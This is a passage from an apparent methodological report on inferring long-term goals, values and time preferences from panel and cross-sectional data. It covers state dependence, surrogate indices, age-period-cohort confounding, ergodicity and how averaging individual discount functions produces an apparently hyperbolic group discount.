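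Heckman therefore estimated a model that allows for lasting differences, drift and state dependence together. Among the older women, the unmeasured influences on work had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, which is roughly what steady drift would produce. After allowing for this, he found some evidence that recent work made later work more likely for the older women. He found none for the younger women, even though their counts were more clearly unequal. The evidence for the older women was modest, because its statistical significance depended on which test he used and on whether he assumed that the unmeasured influences had the same variance every year.

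When Heckman ignored unmeasured differences between women, the estimated effect of recent work was about ten times as large as when he accounted for them. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) reports that ignoring permanent differences roughly doubled the apparent state dependence in data for 2007–2010.

### Persistence without a goal

Suppose an analyst uses a long panel to establish that a particular woman has a 95% chance of working in each year of her adult life. This could be because she wants to work, but several other explanations fit equally well.

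Some of them involve habit in a broad sense. Heckman lists skills learned on the job, the one-off costs of entering the labour force, and the possibility that working changes a woman's preferences and makes her more inclined to work. In the last case, she comes to want to work because of her early jobs, so that desire cannot explain why she took them.

Constraints also affect who works. In Heckman's estimates for the older women, higher family income from other sources and more young children each made work less likely. A woman with no other income may work every year because she has to pay the rent. Another may want a career but never start one because she has nobody to look after her children. In the panel, the first would look strongly attached to work and the second uninterested in it.

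In Heckman's model, a woman works in a given year if her expected lifetime utility is higher from working that year than from not working. An analyst who sees that she worked can infer only that the difference is positive, not why, as with the student who may enjoy studying or only want what it leads to. If she hopes for a promotion ten years later, its weight in her decision also depends on how heavily she discounts the future, which the analyst would have to know or assume.

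An irregular work record is also poor evidence that a person has no goal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that econometricians usually assume they observe only part of what the decision maker knows, so a fully deliberate choice can look random to them. De Paula and Tamer point out that any finite panel also fits an account in which each person's whole sequence of choices was settled in advance. A woman who works for three years, stops for three and then returns may have planned all of it around a child's schooling, but the beta-logistic model would treat whether she works each year as an independent random draw.

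People can also be unaware of their own lasting traits. *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning* (Bunting, Diegert and Maurel, 2023) uses short panels of choices and outcomes such as wages to separate the abilities people know about from those they discover through experience. Its main result assumes that the undiscovered abilities are normally distributed. The separation matters for inferring goals because an undiscovered talent can affect how a career turns out but cannot have been a reason for choosing it.

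### Adding a long record to a short experiment

When long panels are scarce, researchers can use the surrogate index, a method that uses long records of other people to learn more from short records. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed it in *The Surrogate Index* for policies whose effects take years to appear, such as job training meant to raise lifetime earnings.

The method needs two data sets. One is an experiment that records who received the treatment and what happened to everyone soon afterwards. The other is a long record of different people, which contains the same short-term outcomes and also the long-term outcome, but need not show who was treated. The analyst uses the long record to learn how short-term outcomes $S$ and background characteristics $X$ predict the long-term outcome $Y$:

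$$\mu(s,x)=\mathrm{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\,].$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst calculates it for everyone in the experiment. In a randomised trial, the estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's. For example, suppose a programme raises employment after one year by 10 percentage points. If people in the long record who had a job at that stage spent a share of the following decade in work that was 30 points higher than for those who didn't, the estimated long-term effect is 3 points.

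This is right only if three assumptions hold. The first is that treatment is as good as random among people with the same background characteristics, which a randomised trial ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that knowing who was treated does not help predict the long-term outcome among people with the same background and short-term outcomes. The third, comparability, is that short-term outcomes predict long-term ones in the same way in both data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can test these assumptions jointly using the two data sets alone.

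Surrogacy can fail because of the heterogeneity that worried Heckman. In the long record, people who work early also tend to work later, partly because some of them are steady workers by temperament or circumstance. A programme that places an unsteady worker in a job raises early employment without making the worker steadier, so the index overstates the programme's long-term effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden traits can bias the index even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes. In the worst case, a treatment that improves the short-term outcome makes the long-term one worse.

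Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial of GAIN began in the late 1980s, and researchers had followed the participants for 36 quarters, so the long-term effect was already known. Riverside served as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls. Another 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego served as the long record, with their treatment status hidden. The Riverside programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, and the test was how early this effect could have been estimated.

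| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's benefit faded, so an analyst who assumed after six quarters that the effect would last would have estimated it at nearly double its true size. The index, also after six quarters, came within 0.3 points of the true effect.

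This is a good result, but an analyst without the later data would not have known to stop at six quarters, and the index was much too low after one or two. Comparability also failed its test at six quarters, although the violation was small, at about one percentage point. The researchers could run that test only because they had the later data, which they had hidden from the method. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they do not establish that the programme helped. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past trials, which would give later users some evidence that the assumptions hold for similar programmes.

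Technology companies use the same idea over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but high agreement was easier to reach because most of the tests found no significant effect either way. Of the decisions to launch a change based on the index, 79% were also right by the two-month result. Using the index would have led to 65% of the launches which that result supported.

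All these uses estimate an average. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes industry practice, defines the long-run effect as an effect on the population of users. The index assigns each person a number, but that number is the average outcome of people with a similar record. It can be far off for any one of them without making the estimate for the group less accurate.

Ben-Porath's ambiguity therefore applies to this estimate too. An effect of 6.4 percentage points over 36 quarters averages 2.3 extra quarters of work per person. Every participant may have worked two or three extra quarters, or about one in sixteen may have worked all nine years instead of never, with no change for anyone else. We could not tell from either pattern what the participants were aiming for. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so some of the extra work may have been in jobs they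 would not have chosen.

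## Whether older people's values show what the young will come to want

The beta-logistic model gave each woman a chance of working that stayed the same from year to year, but what people want may change as they grow older. A survey of adults aged 20 to 80 may not show how, even though it includes people at every age. If 70-year-olds care more about security than 20-year-olds do, the 20-year-olds may come to care about it too, or the 70-year-olds may have cared about it all their lives because they grew up in harder times.

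Psychologists have mostly studied this question through values, the abstract ideals that guide people. Values are broader than long-term goals, but they affect which goals a person takes up. The most widely used framework, by Shalom Schwartz, arranges ten values in a circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence, which combines benevolence towards people one knows with universalism, a concern for everyone and for nature. The tenth value, hedonism, sits between openness and self-enhancement.

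In cross-sectional surveys from many countries, older people generally put more weight on conservation and self-transcendence, and younger people on openness and self-enhancement. Many psychologists infer that people's values shift in this way as they age. Political scientists such as Ronald Inglehart argue instead that values form in youth and then barely change, so the old differ from the young because they grew up in a poorer society. If Inglehart is right, the answers of today's 70-year-olds largely reflect conditions in the 1950s and 1960s and would help little in predicting what today's students will want in fifty years.

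### Age, birth year and date

A person's age equals the current year minus their year of birth. Suppose that a value $V$ rises by $\alpha$ with each year of age $A$, by $\beta$ with each later year of birth $C$, and by $\gamma$ with each calendar year $P$, because of events that affect everybody at once (a period effect). Then, apart from a constant,

$$V=\alpha A+\beta C+\gamma P,\qquad A=P-C.$$

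In a single snapshot, $P$ is the same for everybody, so a person who is a year older than another was also born a year earlier. The difference between the two is $\alpha-\beta$, and adding more respondents will not separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$.

A panel adds a second comparison, but it doesn't add enough:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two people a year apart in age, on the same date | $\alpha-\beta$ |
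| The same person a year later | $\alpha+\gamma$ |
| Two people of the same age, a year apart in date | $\beta+\gamma$ |

The third row is the second minus the first, which leaves two equations for three unknowns. Adding any number $d$ to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and subtracting it from $\gamma$ gives the same data, because $d(A+C-P)$ is always zero. To choose among the solutions, an analyst has to make an assumption, usually that period effects are absent or that a few measured variables capture them.

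The ambiguity concerns only straight-line trends. Changing $d$ tilts the lines for age, birth year and date, but leaves any bends unchanged. If people change quickly in their twenties and slowly after forty, a panel can reveal the slowdown even when the overall direction of change with age remains in doubt.

### Twelve years with the same Dutch people

The longest study of this kind in a general population outside Germany used the Dutch LISS panel. The panel's organisers drew households at random from the population register and lent a computer to those without one. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, analysed the 1,599 people who rated the same 36 values in all seven waves between 2008 and 2020. These people were 16 to 84 years old at the start. They made up 24% of the 6,700 people who answered in 2008 and were nearly four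 years older on average.

Leijen and colleagues scored each value relative to the respondent's own average, because some people rate everything highly. They sorted respondents into the Silent generation (born 1925–45), Baby-boomers (1946–64), Generation X (1965–79) and Millennials (1980–92).

Hedonism, or interest in pleasure and comfort, is the clearest case where the snapshot would mislead. In 2008 the Millennials, at an average age of 21, scored 0.60 on it, while the Silent generation, at 68, scored 0.08. No generation's score changed significantly over the next twelve years, although the 2008 gap would suggest that young people's scores fall by about 0.011 a year. Leijen and colleagues conclude that the difference is generational.

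That conclusion needs the assumption about period effects. Here are two accounts that both fit the figures:

| Effect per year | Generations differ | People age while the country changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing ($\alpha$) | 0 | −0.011 |
| Later birth ($\beta$) | +0.011 | 0 |
| Calendar date ($\gamma$) | 0 | +0.011 |

On the first account, today's Millennials will still score about 0.60 when they are 68. On the second, they will do so only if the country keeps drifting towards hedonism for another half-century. If the drift had stopped in 2008, they would end up at 0.08, like the old people in the snapshot. The first account is simpler, and it would be a coincidence for a national trend to cancel ageing exactly, but the panel alone cannot rule out the second account.

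For other values, the young did move towards the old. The table compares the gap between Millennials and Generation X in 2008 with how far the Millennials then moved. The last column shows the fitted yearly changes multiplied by twelve, for a group with the Millennials' mix of men, women and graduates.

| Value | Generation X minus Millennials, 2008 | Change among Millennials, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|
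| Stimulation | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| Power | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Security | +0.31 | +0.44 |
| Universalism | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Self-direction | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Hedonism | −0.11 | +0.11 (not significant) |

The snapshot gave the right direction for all six values that changed, but the wrong amount. Generation X was 16 years older than the Millennials, yet in only 12 years the Millennials' values changed by more than the whole gap between the two groups. One possible reason is that Generation X had never held the values the Millennials started with. Another is that events during those years affected the results. Leijen and colleagues mention the aftermath of the 2008 credit crisis, fear of terrorism and the refugee crisis, any of which might have made people of every age care more about security, and the two middle generations did come to care more about it. The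 figures are also rough because the Millennial group has only 106 members.

Individuals varied around these averages. In the fitted model, the yearly change in stimulation has a standard deviation of about 0.04 among people of the same generation, sex and education. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a tenth of Millennials and about a third of Baby-boomers came to value an exciting life more during those years, although the average fell in both generations.

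### How well people kept their place

A panel can also show whether the people who cared most about a value in 2008 were still the ones who cared most in 2020. Leijen and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.44 over the twelve years, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. The average among Millennials was 0.34. Squaring 0.44 gives 0.19, so a person's standing in 2008 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in standing twelve years later.

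Much of the loss probably comes from errors in the answers rather than changes in the values. The correlation was only 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and other studies have found a correlation of about 0.75 after only six weeks, when few people can have changed their outlook on life. If the errors in different waves are independent and equally large, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives an estimate of 0.83 for how well the underlying order held between 2009 and 2020. Someone with twelve-year records would therefore do well to average several waves before concluding that a person has changed.

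For each person, Leijen and colleagues also ranked the nine values they could measure and correlated the 2008 ranking with the 2020 one. The average correlation was 0.61 overall and 0.48 for Millennials, and a quarter of Millennials had correlations below 0.30. Even these averages overstate how consistent individuals were. Most Dutch people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so two strangers' rankings would also have correlated.

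### One panel, two explanations

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, reanalysed the same panel and reached a different conclusion about where age differences come from. Their sample was the 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 with at least one complete set of answers, observed 3.1 times on average. They ended the data in 2019 to exclude the pandemic, divided people into ten birth cohorts, and used economic growth and unemployment to account for period effects.

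Within individuals, universalism rose by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Over eleven years, that adds up to about a quarter of a standard deviation for universalism and less for the others. Average benevolence, conformity and self-direction did not change, but benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. Cross-sectional studies had led researchers to expect conformity to keep rising in old age.

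The two studies found broadly similar differences between age groups and mostly similar changes within people. Leijen and colleagues had attributed the differences between age groups to generation, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu attributed most of them to age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu note that the two models assign the same differences to different parameters.

The identity explains this. Leijen and colleagues start everyone in 2008 and let each generation have its own starting level. Those levels differ by $\alpha-\beta$, so ageing could produce the same differences. Smallenbroek and Stanciu compare people of similar birth years who joined the panel at different ages. But two people born in the same year can join at different ages only by joining in different years, so the effects of whatever happened in the country between those years will look like ageing, except for the part that growth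 and unemployment capture.

Both studies find a generational difference in hedonism, with earlier-born people valuing it less. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the second team measured hedonism by a single item, "a comfortable life", while the first also included pleasure.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in people's answers is between different people and half is within the same person over time. They describe the within-person half as value change. That seems too strong, because allowing each person their own steady trend explained only 1–2% of the total variation. The rest of the within-person half consists of fluctuations and unreliable answers.

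A New Zealand panel that followed 3,434 adults for three years shows how easily differences between age groups get mixed up with changes within people. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, older participants were more conservative than younger ones, but individuals became less conservative over time. Leijen and colleagues summarise the same study as finding an increase in conservation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu add that individuals' ratings of the other three groups of values also fell. All four groups cannot fall relative to one another, so participants may simply have given lower ratings each time they answered. This is why both Dutch studies subtract each person's average rating.

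### Life goals in Germany

Since 1990, participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel have rated the importance of things closer to long-term goals: career success, being able to afford things, owning a house, a happy partnership, having children, seeing the world, fulfilling their potential, being there for others, and social or political involvement.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed these ratings from 1990 to 2016 in a sample of 19,566. The people in the first wave were born between 1966 and 1976 and were 21 on average. A second panel covered 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were 28 on average, to 2017. The activists had answered a different questionnaire, which asked them to rate ten Schwartz values, so the researchers gave both questionnaires to another 1,027 people to check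 that the two measured similar things.

In both panels, all four groups of values changed up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose and self-enhancement fell, as expected from cross-sections. Openness declined overall in the general population and followed a curve among the activists. In the general population, conservation and self-enhancement also changed differently in people with and without a university-level education, so the values of a student and an apprentice of the same age will probably develop differently.

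In the Socio-Economic Panel, "conservation" consists of two items, a happy partnership and having children. The rise in conservation therefore means that people in their twenties and thirties came to care more about having a family, which is a more specific change in their goals than becoming more traditional. "Self-enhancement" similarly means career success and being able to afford things.

Because the participants were born within about ten years of each other, generation can explain little of what changed. But age and date still rose together, and the first wave of the general panel took place in the year of German reunification. These studies estimate $\alpha+\gamma$ well but do not separate $\alpha$ from $\gamma$.

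Waves taken many years apart in the same panel can at least show whether an age pattern persists. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe work by Cheung and Lucas, who compared waves from the 1990s with waves from 2004 and 2008. In both periods, family goals were most important around age 30. In the 1990s they were less important around age 60, but in the later waves they stayed fairly level after the peak. A 30-year-old in 1992 who looked at 60-year-olds would have expected family to become less important with age, and the later waves did not support that expectation. Career success, however, became less important across the lifespan.

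Even where a goal reliably fades with age, the reason may be that people have become less able to pursue it. *Cooperation and conflict in romantic partners' personal projects* summarises a theory by the psychologist Paul Baltes and colleagues, in which young adults aim for growth, middle-aged adults try to keep what they have, and older adults try to limit losses. The paper links these stages to declining health and a narrowing social circle. On that theory, a 75-year-old who wants above all to keep living at home may have the same underlying preferences as a 25-year-old who wants to travel, but fewer ways to act on them.

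### When one person's course matches the crowd's

Physicists have had a name since the nineteenth century for the condition under which a crowd at one moment can stand in for an individual over time. A process is ergodic if statistics taken across people at one time equal those of one person over time. For human data this has two parts:

- homogeneity: everyone follows the same statistical process, with the same averages, variances and relations between variables;
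- stationarity: those properties do not change over time.

MATILDA's *Ergodicity*, a guide by methodologists in Utrecht, explains that if both conditions hold, a researcher can learn as much from one person as from a large sample. World B from the beginning of the report does not meet the first condition, because half of its people always study and half always work. The second condition does not hold when values develop with age.

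The conditions apply to relations between variables as well as to averages. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any typist who speeds up makes more errors. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* explains that a correlation computed across people on one occasion is a weighted sum of the correlation between people's long-run averages and the correlation within people over time. Robinson used the same formula for areas instead of persons. The weights depend on how much of each variable's variation consists of stable differences between people. For the Dutch values that share is about half, so both weights are about 0.5. If two values had a correlation of −0.6 between people and +0.6 within them, a one-day survey would find a correlation close to zero.

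Hamaker (2024) points out in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* that the within-person correlation in this sum pools everyone's fluctuations, so it can differ from the average of the correlations found by studying each person separately.

### Six samples and a disputed comparison

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) tested whether findings about groups generalize to individuals. It used six existing data sets from the United States and the Netherlands, each containing many measurements of the same people. In one, 78 people, just over half of them with an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Another recorded heart rhythms, and the other four tracked positive and negative mood.

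The method arranges the data as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A correlation down a column describes one person over time, and a correlation along a row is what a cross-sectional study would report. Both use the same people and measurements, so sampling different populations cannot explain differences between them.

| Pair of variables | Across people on one occasion | Within a person, on average | Spread of the within-person figures (SD) |
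|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood, depressed patients | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| Positive and negative mood (high arousal), Dutch volunteers | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.22 |

Fisher and colleagues found agreement in four of nine such comparisons and disagreement in the other five. Simple averages agreed more often, with 14 of 15 about the same whether calculated by row or by column.

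Their most striking claim was that individuals varied far more than the group did. On a scale from 0 to 100, depressed mood had a standard deviation of 22.0 within people but only 2.8 for the group. Across all the variables, the individual figure averaged nearly eight times the group figure. But the group figure measures how much the average of 78 people varied from one occasion to the next, and averaging 78 people divides the spread by roughly $\sqrt{78}$, or 8.8, whatever the people are like. The ratios in that sample ran from 7.0 to 9.9. Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a letter that a standard error does not measure individual differences.

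In *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia treat the group figures as a measure of how much one sample's cross-sectional estimates vary over time. Researchers can use this to see how much a survey's result depends on the day. But it doesn't measure how much people differ from each other, so the eightfold ratio cannot show that group figures hide that much individual variation.

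The last column of the table is sounder evidence. With about 130 answers per person, chance alone would spread the correlations between fear and avoidance by roughly 0.08, but the observed spread was 0.23. It was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the tendency of each answer to resemble the one before, so people really did differ in how the two were related. Lundh points out in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (2023) that a few participants avoided less when they were more afraid, although every cross-section gave a positive correlation.

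Other studies of individuals have found the same kind of variety. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 30 people in which the relation between mood and the stress hormone cortisol differed greatly from person to person, even though mood disorders are associated with higher cortisol on average. Lundh reports that when Peter Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell analysed individuals' repeated answers to a "Big Five" personality questionnaire, they found two, three or four dimensions, depending on the person. The five traits describe differences between people, and nobody in that analysis varied from day to day along all five.

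### A weaker condition

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition is stricter than necessary. Group and individual results may agree once an analyst has accounted for how people differ or change, which they call conditional equivalence. A randomised trial is one way to achieve this, because random assignment balances unmeasured differences between people. The result then describes the effect within an average person, provided the effect is stable over time.

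A 20-year-old could learn from 70-year-olds even if values change with age, as long as everyone's values follow the same curve with age, whatever their year of birth and whatever happened in the meantime. If graduates and non-graduates follow different curves, as in Germany, the 20-year-old can look at older people with the same education.

Adolf and Fried acknowledge that the number of such conditions depends on the subject, and that the conclusions may stop being meaningful if there are too many. After Leijen and colleagues allowed for generation, sex, education and age within the generation, people in the Dutch panel still differed in how their values changed. Some of the remaining influences, such as parenthood and migration, might be measurable, and both have changed people's values in other studies. But a 20-year-old doesn't yet know whether they will have children, so such a condition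 can explain a change afterwards but can't help anyone predict it.

### Reaction times and the brain

Most of Fisher and colleagues' samples were small and included many patients. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents from a large American study of brain development. In the scanner, each participant did 360 trials of a task that tests self-control. On 300 trials, they had to press a button as quickly as possible to show which way an arrow pointed. On the other 60, a stop signal followed the arrow, and they had to avoid pressing the button.

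Mistry and colleagues correlated average brain activity with average performance across participants. They then examined whether each participant's brain activity rose or fell on slower or faster trials. The time a person needs to stop can't be observed directly on a single trial, so they used a statistical model to infer it from the pattern of responses. The main analyses covered 4,423 participants, and the analysis of how long people deliberately delayed a response in case a stop signal came covered 4,137.

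The two sets of results often had opposite signs, even for reaction time, which is measured without a model. Within people, reaction time was related to activity in 13 of the 14 brain networks examined, but between people the relation reached the same level of significance in only about half of them. With a sample this large, chance is unlikely to explain the reversals. However, the analysis between people used the difference in activity between successful stopping and ordinary responding, whereas the analysis within people used the signal from trial to trial. This makes the comparison less direct than Fisher and colleagues' grid and may explain some of the disagreement.

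The relation between brain and behaviour also differed between participants who adjusted their self-control to the demands of the task and those who adjusted it in unhelpful ways. Averaging the within-person results over all 4,423 participants therefore produces another composite, even though the researchers observed each person hundreds of times.

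## What averaging does to people's patience

A long-term goal can explain what someone does today only if they care enough about the future. Economists describe this with a discount function $D(t)$, the weight a person gives now to a reward $t$ years away. An analyst who doesn't know this function cannot tell a patient student with a modest ambition from an impatient one with a great ambition.

Under exponential discounting, each extra year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion, so $D(t)=\delta^t$, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. This equals $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example $D(t)=1/(1+kt)$, the weight falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Behavioural economists mostly use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Cheung (2024) describes as a constant rate plus a premium on rewards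 available immediately. This premium is called present bias.

The form of the discount function affects whether a person's preferences change as rewards come closer. An exponential discounter who prefers $15 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days will still prefer the $15 on day 100, but a hyperbolic discounter with the same initial preference may switch to the $10, which economists call time inconsistency.

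### Two consistent people and an inconsistent average

Take one patient person with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and one impatient person with a factor of 0.5.

| Weight on a reward | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient person | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.349 |
| Impatient person | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.175 |

Suppose the composite agent, who uses the average weights, can have either 10 now or 13.7 next year. The later reward is worth $13.7\times0.7=9.6$, so the composite takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by a year, the 10 is worth 7 and the 13.7 is worth $13.7\times0.53=7.3$, so the composite waits for the 13.7. Neither person changes their choice this way. The patient one waits for the 13.7 in both cases, and the impatient one takes the 10 in both.

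The composite grows more patient with distance because the impatient person gives distant rewards almost no weight. That person contributes 36% of the combined weight on a reward one year away, but only 0.3% on one ten years away. For rewards far enough ahead, the composite discounts almost exactly like the patient person.

With many people, the average can be an exact hyperbola. Suppose that everyone discounts exponentially and that their rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves on the positive numbers, with parameters $a$ and $b$ and mean $a/b$. The average weight on a reward at time $t$ is

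$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,\frac{b^a r^{a-1}e^{-br}}{\Gamma(a)}\,dr=\left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^{a}.$$

The two exponentials multiply to $e^{-(b+t)r}$, so the integral is the same as for the gamma distribution, with $b+t$ in place of $b$. When $a=1$, the result is the hyperbola $1/(1+t/b)$. The composite's discount rate at time $t$ is $a/(b+t)$, so it starts at the average rate and falls towards zero.

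Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this averaging to a survey of 2,160 economists, who each named the interest rate they would use to weigh future costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. Even if every economist believed in a constant rate, their disagreement about its value would make the effective rate for society fall considerably over time. For example, if the answers average 4% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the effective rate is 4% at first, 2% after 44 years and 1.2% after a century.

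These economists were advising on public projects, not reporting their own patience. The calculation also treats every difference between their answers as a lasting disagreement. Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts and found that they differed on the best rate, but more than three quarters would accept 2%. If experts can settle on one rate, averaging their first choices exaggerates the decline.

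### What the analyst averages

The hyperbola appears when an analyst averages valuations, meaning what each person says a future reward is worth now. Other summaries of the same people don't produce it.

In a crowd of exponential discounters, the median valuation is also exponential. The person with the median discount rate gives the median valuation at every delay, so the median valuation at delay $t$ is $e^{-r_m t}$, where $r_m$ is the median rate.

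Another is the share of people who choose the later of two rewards. Someone prefers 13.7 a year later to 10 if their discount factor is above $10/13.7=0.73$, however far away the first reward is, so in the example half of the people wait at every date. In *Random Intertemporal Choice*, Lu and Saito (2018) prove that choice frequencies can reveal the whole distribution of attitudes to delay. Their test for exponential discounting includes a version of the condition that this share stays constant.

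Analysts can test for time inconsistency even with cross-sections by offering the near version of a choice to one random sample and the distant version to another. If more people wait in the distant version, some individuals must be time-inconsistent. If the share stays the same, some may still be time-inconsistent, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

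Perhaps some cleverer way of combining people would produce a consistent composite. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that none exists under fairly mild conditions. They consider people who each discount exponentially, with different discount factors, and who must share one stream of consumption over several periods. A rule turns their preferences into a single smooth utility function. If the rule respects unanimity, so that the group prefers whatever every member prefers, and if it is also time-consistent, then it must be dictatorial. It follows one member, or members who share the same discount factor, and ignores everyone else. (Majority voting runs into a different problem, because the group's preferences can go round in circles.)

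One of their examples shows why a compromise discount factor fails. One person has a factor of 0 and cares only about the first period, another has a factor of 1 and counts all periods equally, and the composite uses 0.5. Consider a change that adds 1 unit in the first period, subtracts 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. The first person gains 1, and so does the second, since $1-6+6=1$. For the composite, the change is worth $1-3+1.5=-0.5$, so maximizing the composite's value would mean rejecting a change that both people want.

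For weighted averages, Jackson and Yariv prove that the composite is present-biased whenever at least two people with different discount factors have some weight. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the composite's discount weight at time $t$ is exactly $1/(1+t)$, which is the gamma result with $a=b=1$. They warn that econometricians who estimate one set of preferences for a varied population are in effect averaging, so they may find present bias in people whose preferences are consistent over time.

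Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem requires the group both to be consistent and to judge the future in the same way every year. Without the second requirement, a group can keep to its plans if each member's weight is multiplied by their discount factor each year. In the two-person example, equal weights in the first year would become shares of 64% for the patient person and 36% for the impatient one in the second. With these weights, the composite still prefers to wait when the choice between 10 and 13.7 becomes immediate.

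Millner and Heal illustrate the choice between the two approaches with twins who each inherit half of a fortune. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of her half. A planner who again gave both twins equal weight would want to take money from the patient one, which seems unfair. However, shifting weights are little help to someone who fits a composite to a new survey every year, because each survey counts everybody equally again.

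Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people make such decisions for others. Sixty participants chose between payoffs for groups of three. The experimenters built the discount factors into the payoffs, so nobody actually had to wait. In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever happened:

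| | Payoffs from the earlier reward (105) | Payoffs from the later reward (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reward is immediate | 105 and 105 | 32 and 144 |
| Both rewards one period further away | 21 and 95 | 6 and 130 |

The earlier reward has the higher total in the first row, and the later reward does in the second. More than a third of the participants switched their choice to match. Across all such pairs, three quarters of the participants were present-biased and only one participant was time-consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality. The experiment shows that people can produce a present bias simply by adding up the interests of others. It is not evidence about the participants' own patience, because none of them faced a delay.

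### How much bias individuals have

Averaging cannot be the whole explanation for hyperbolic discounting. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, describes an experiment that asked people how much they would need to receive later in place of $15 today. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after one year and $100 after three years, which imply yearly rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. If everyone had answered as an exponential discounter, the median rate would have been the same for all three delays, so at least some people must have answered differently.

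More recent experiments find a much smaller departure. Taisuke Imai and colleagues combined studies in which people divide money between dates, and found that people on average multiply the value of anything later by an extra 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 would mean no present bias. In a 2009 experiment on a representative sample of Danish adults, economists found no support for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and a significant portion of the adults discounted exponentially. The forum post *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* quotes estimates in which the discount rate falls only from 6.7% for a delay of one day to 5.1% for a year, which is too little to distinguish from a constant rate.

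Some of these figures are pooled. Averaging exponential discounters adds apparent present bias, so a low pooled estimate still suggests that the typical person has little present bias, unless people with the opposite bias cancel it out. Jackson and Yariv describe the wider evidence as mixed. Many people look consistent in simple laboratory choices about money, but models with present bias explain saving and gym membership use well.

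Even a hyperbolic pattern in one person's answers may have little to do with time. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found that the pattern is associated with inconsistent answers and with uncertainty about one's own choices. It grew stronger when they made the problems more complicated, and it appeared almost unchanged in similar calculations that involved no delay, so part of it seems to come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. An IRL program that assumes every choice deliberately expresses a preference would count these mistakes as impatience.

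### Procrastination in one person and in a crowd

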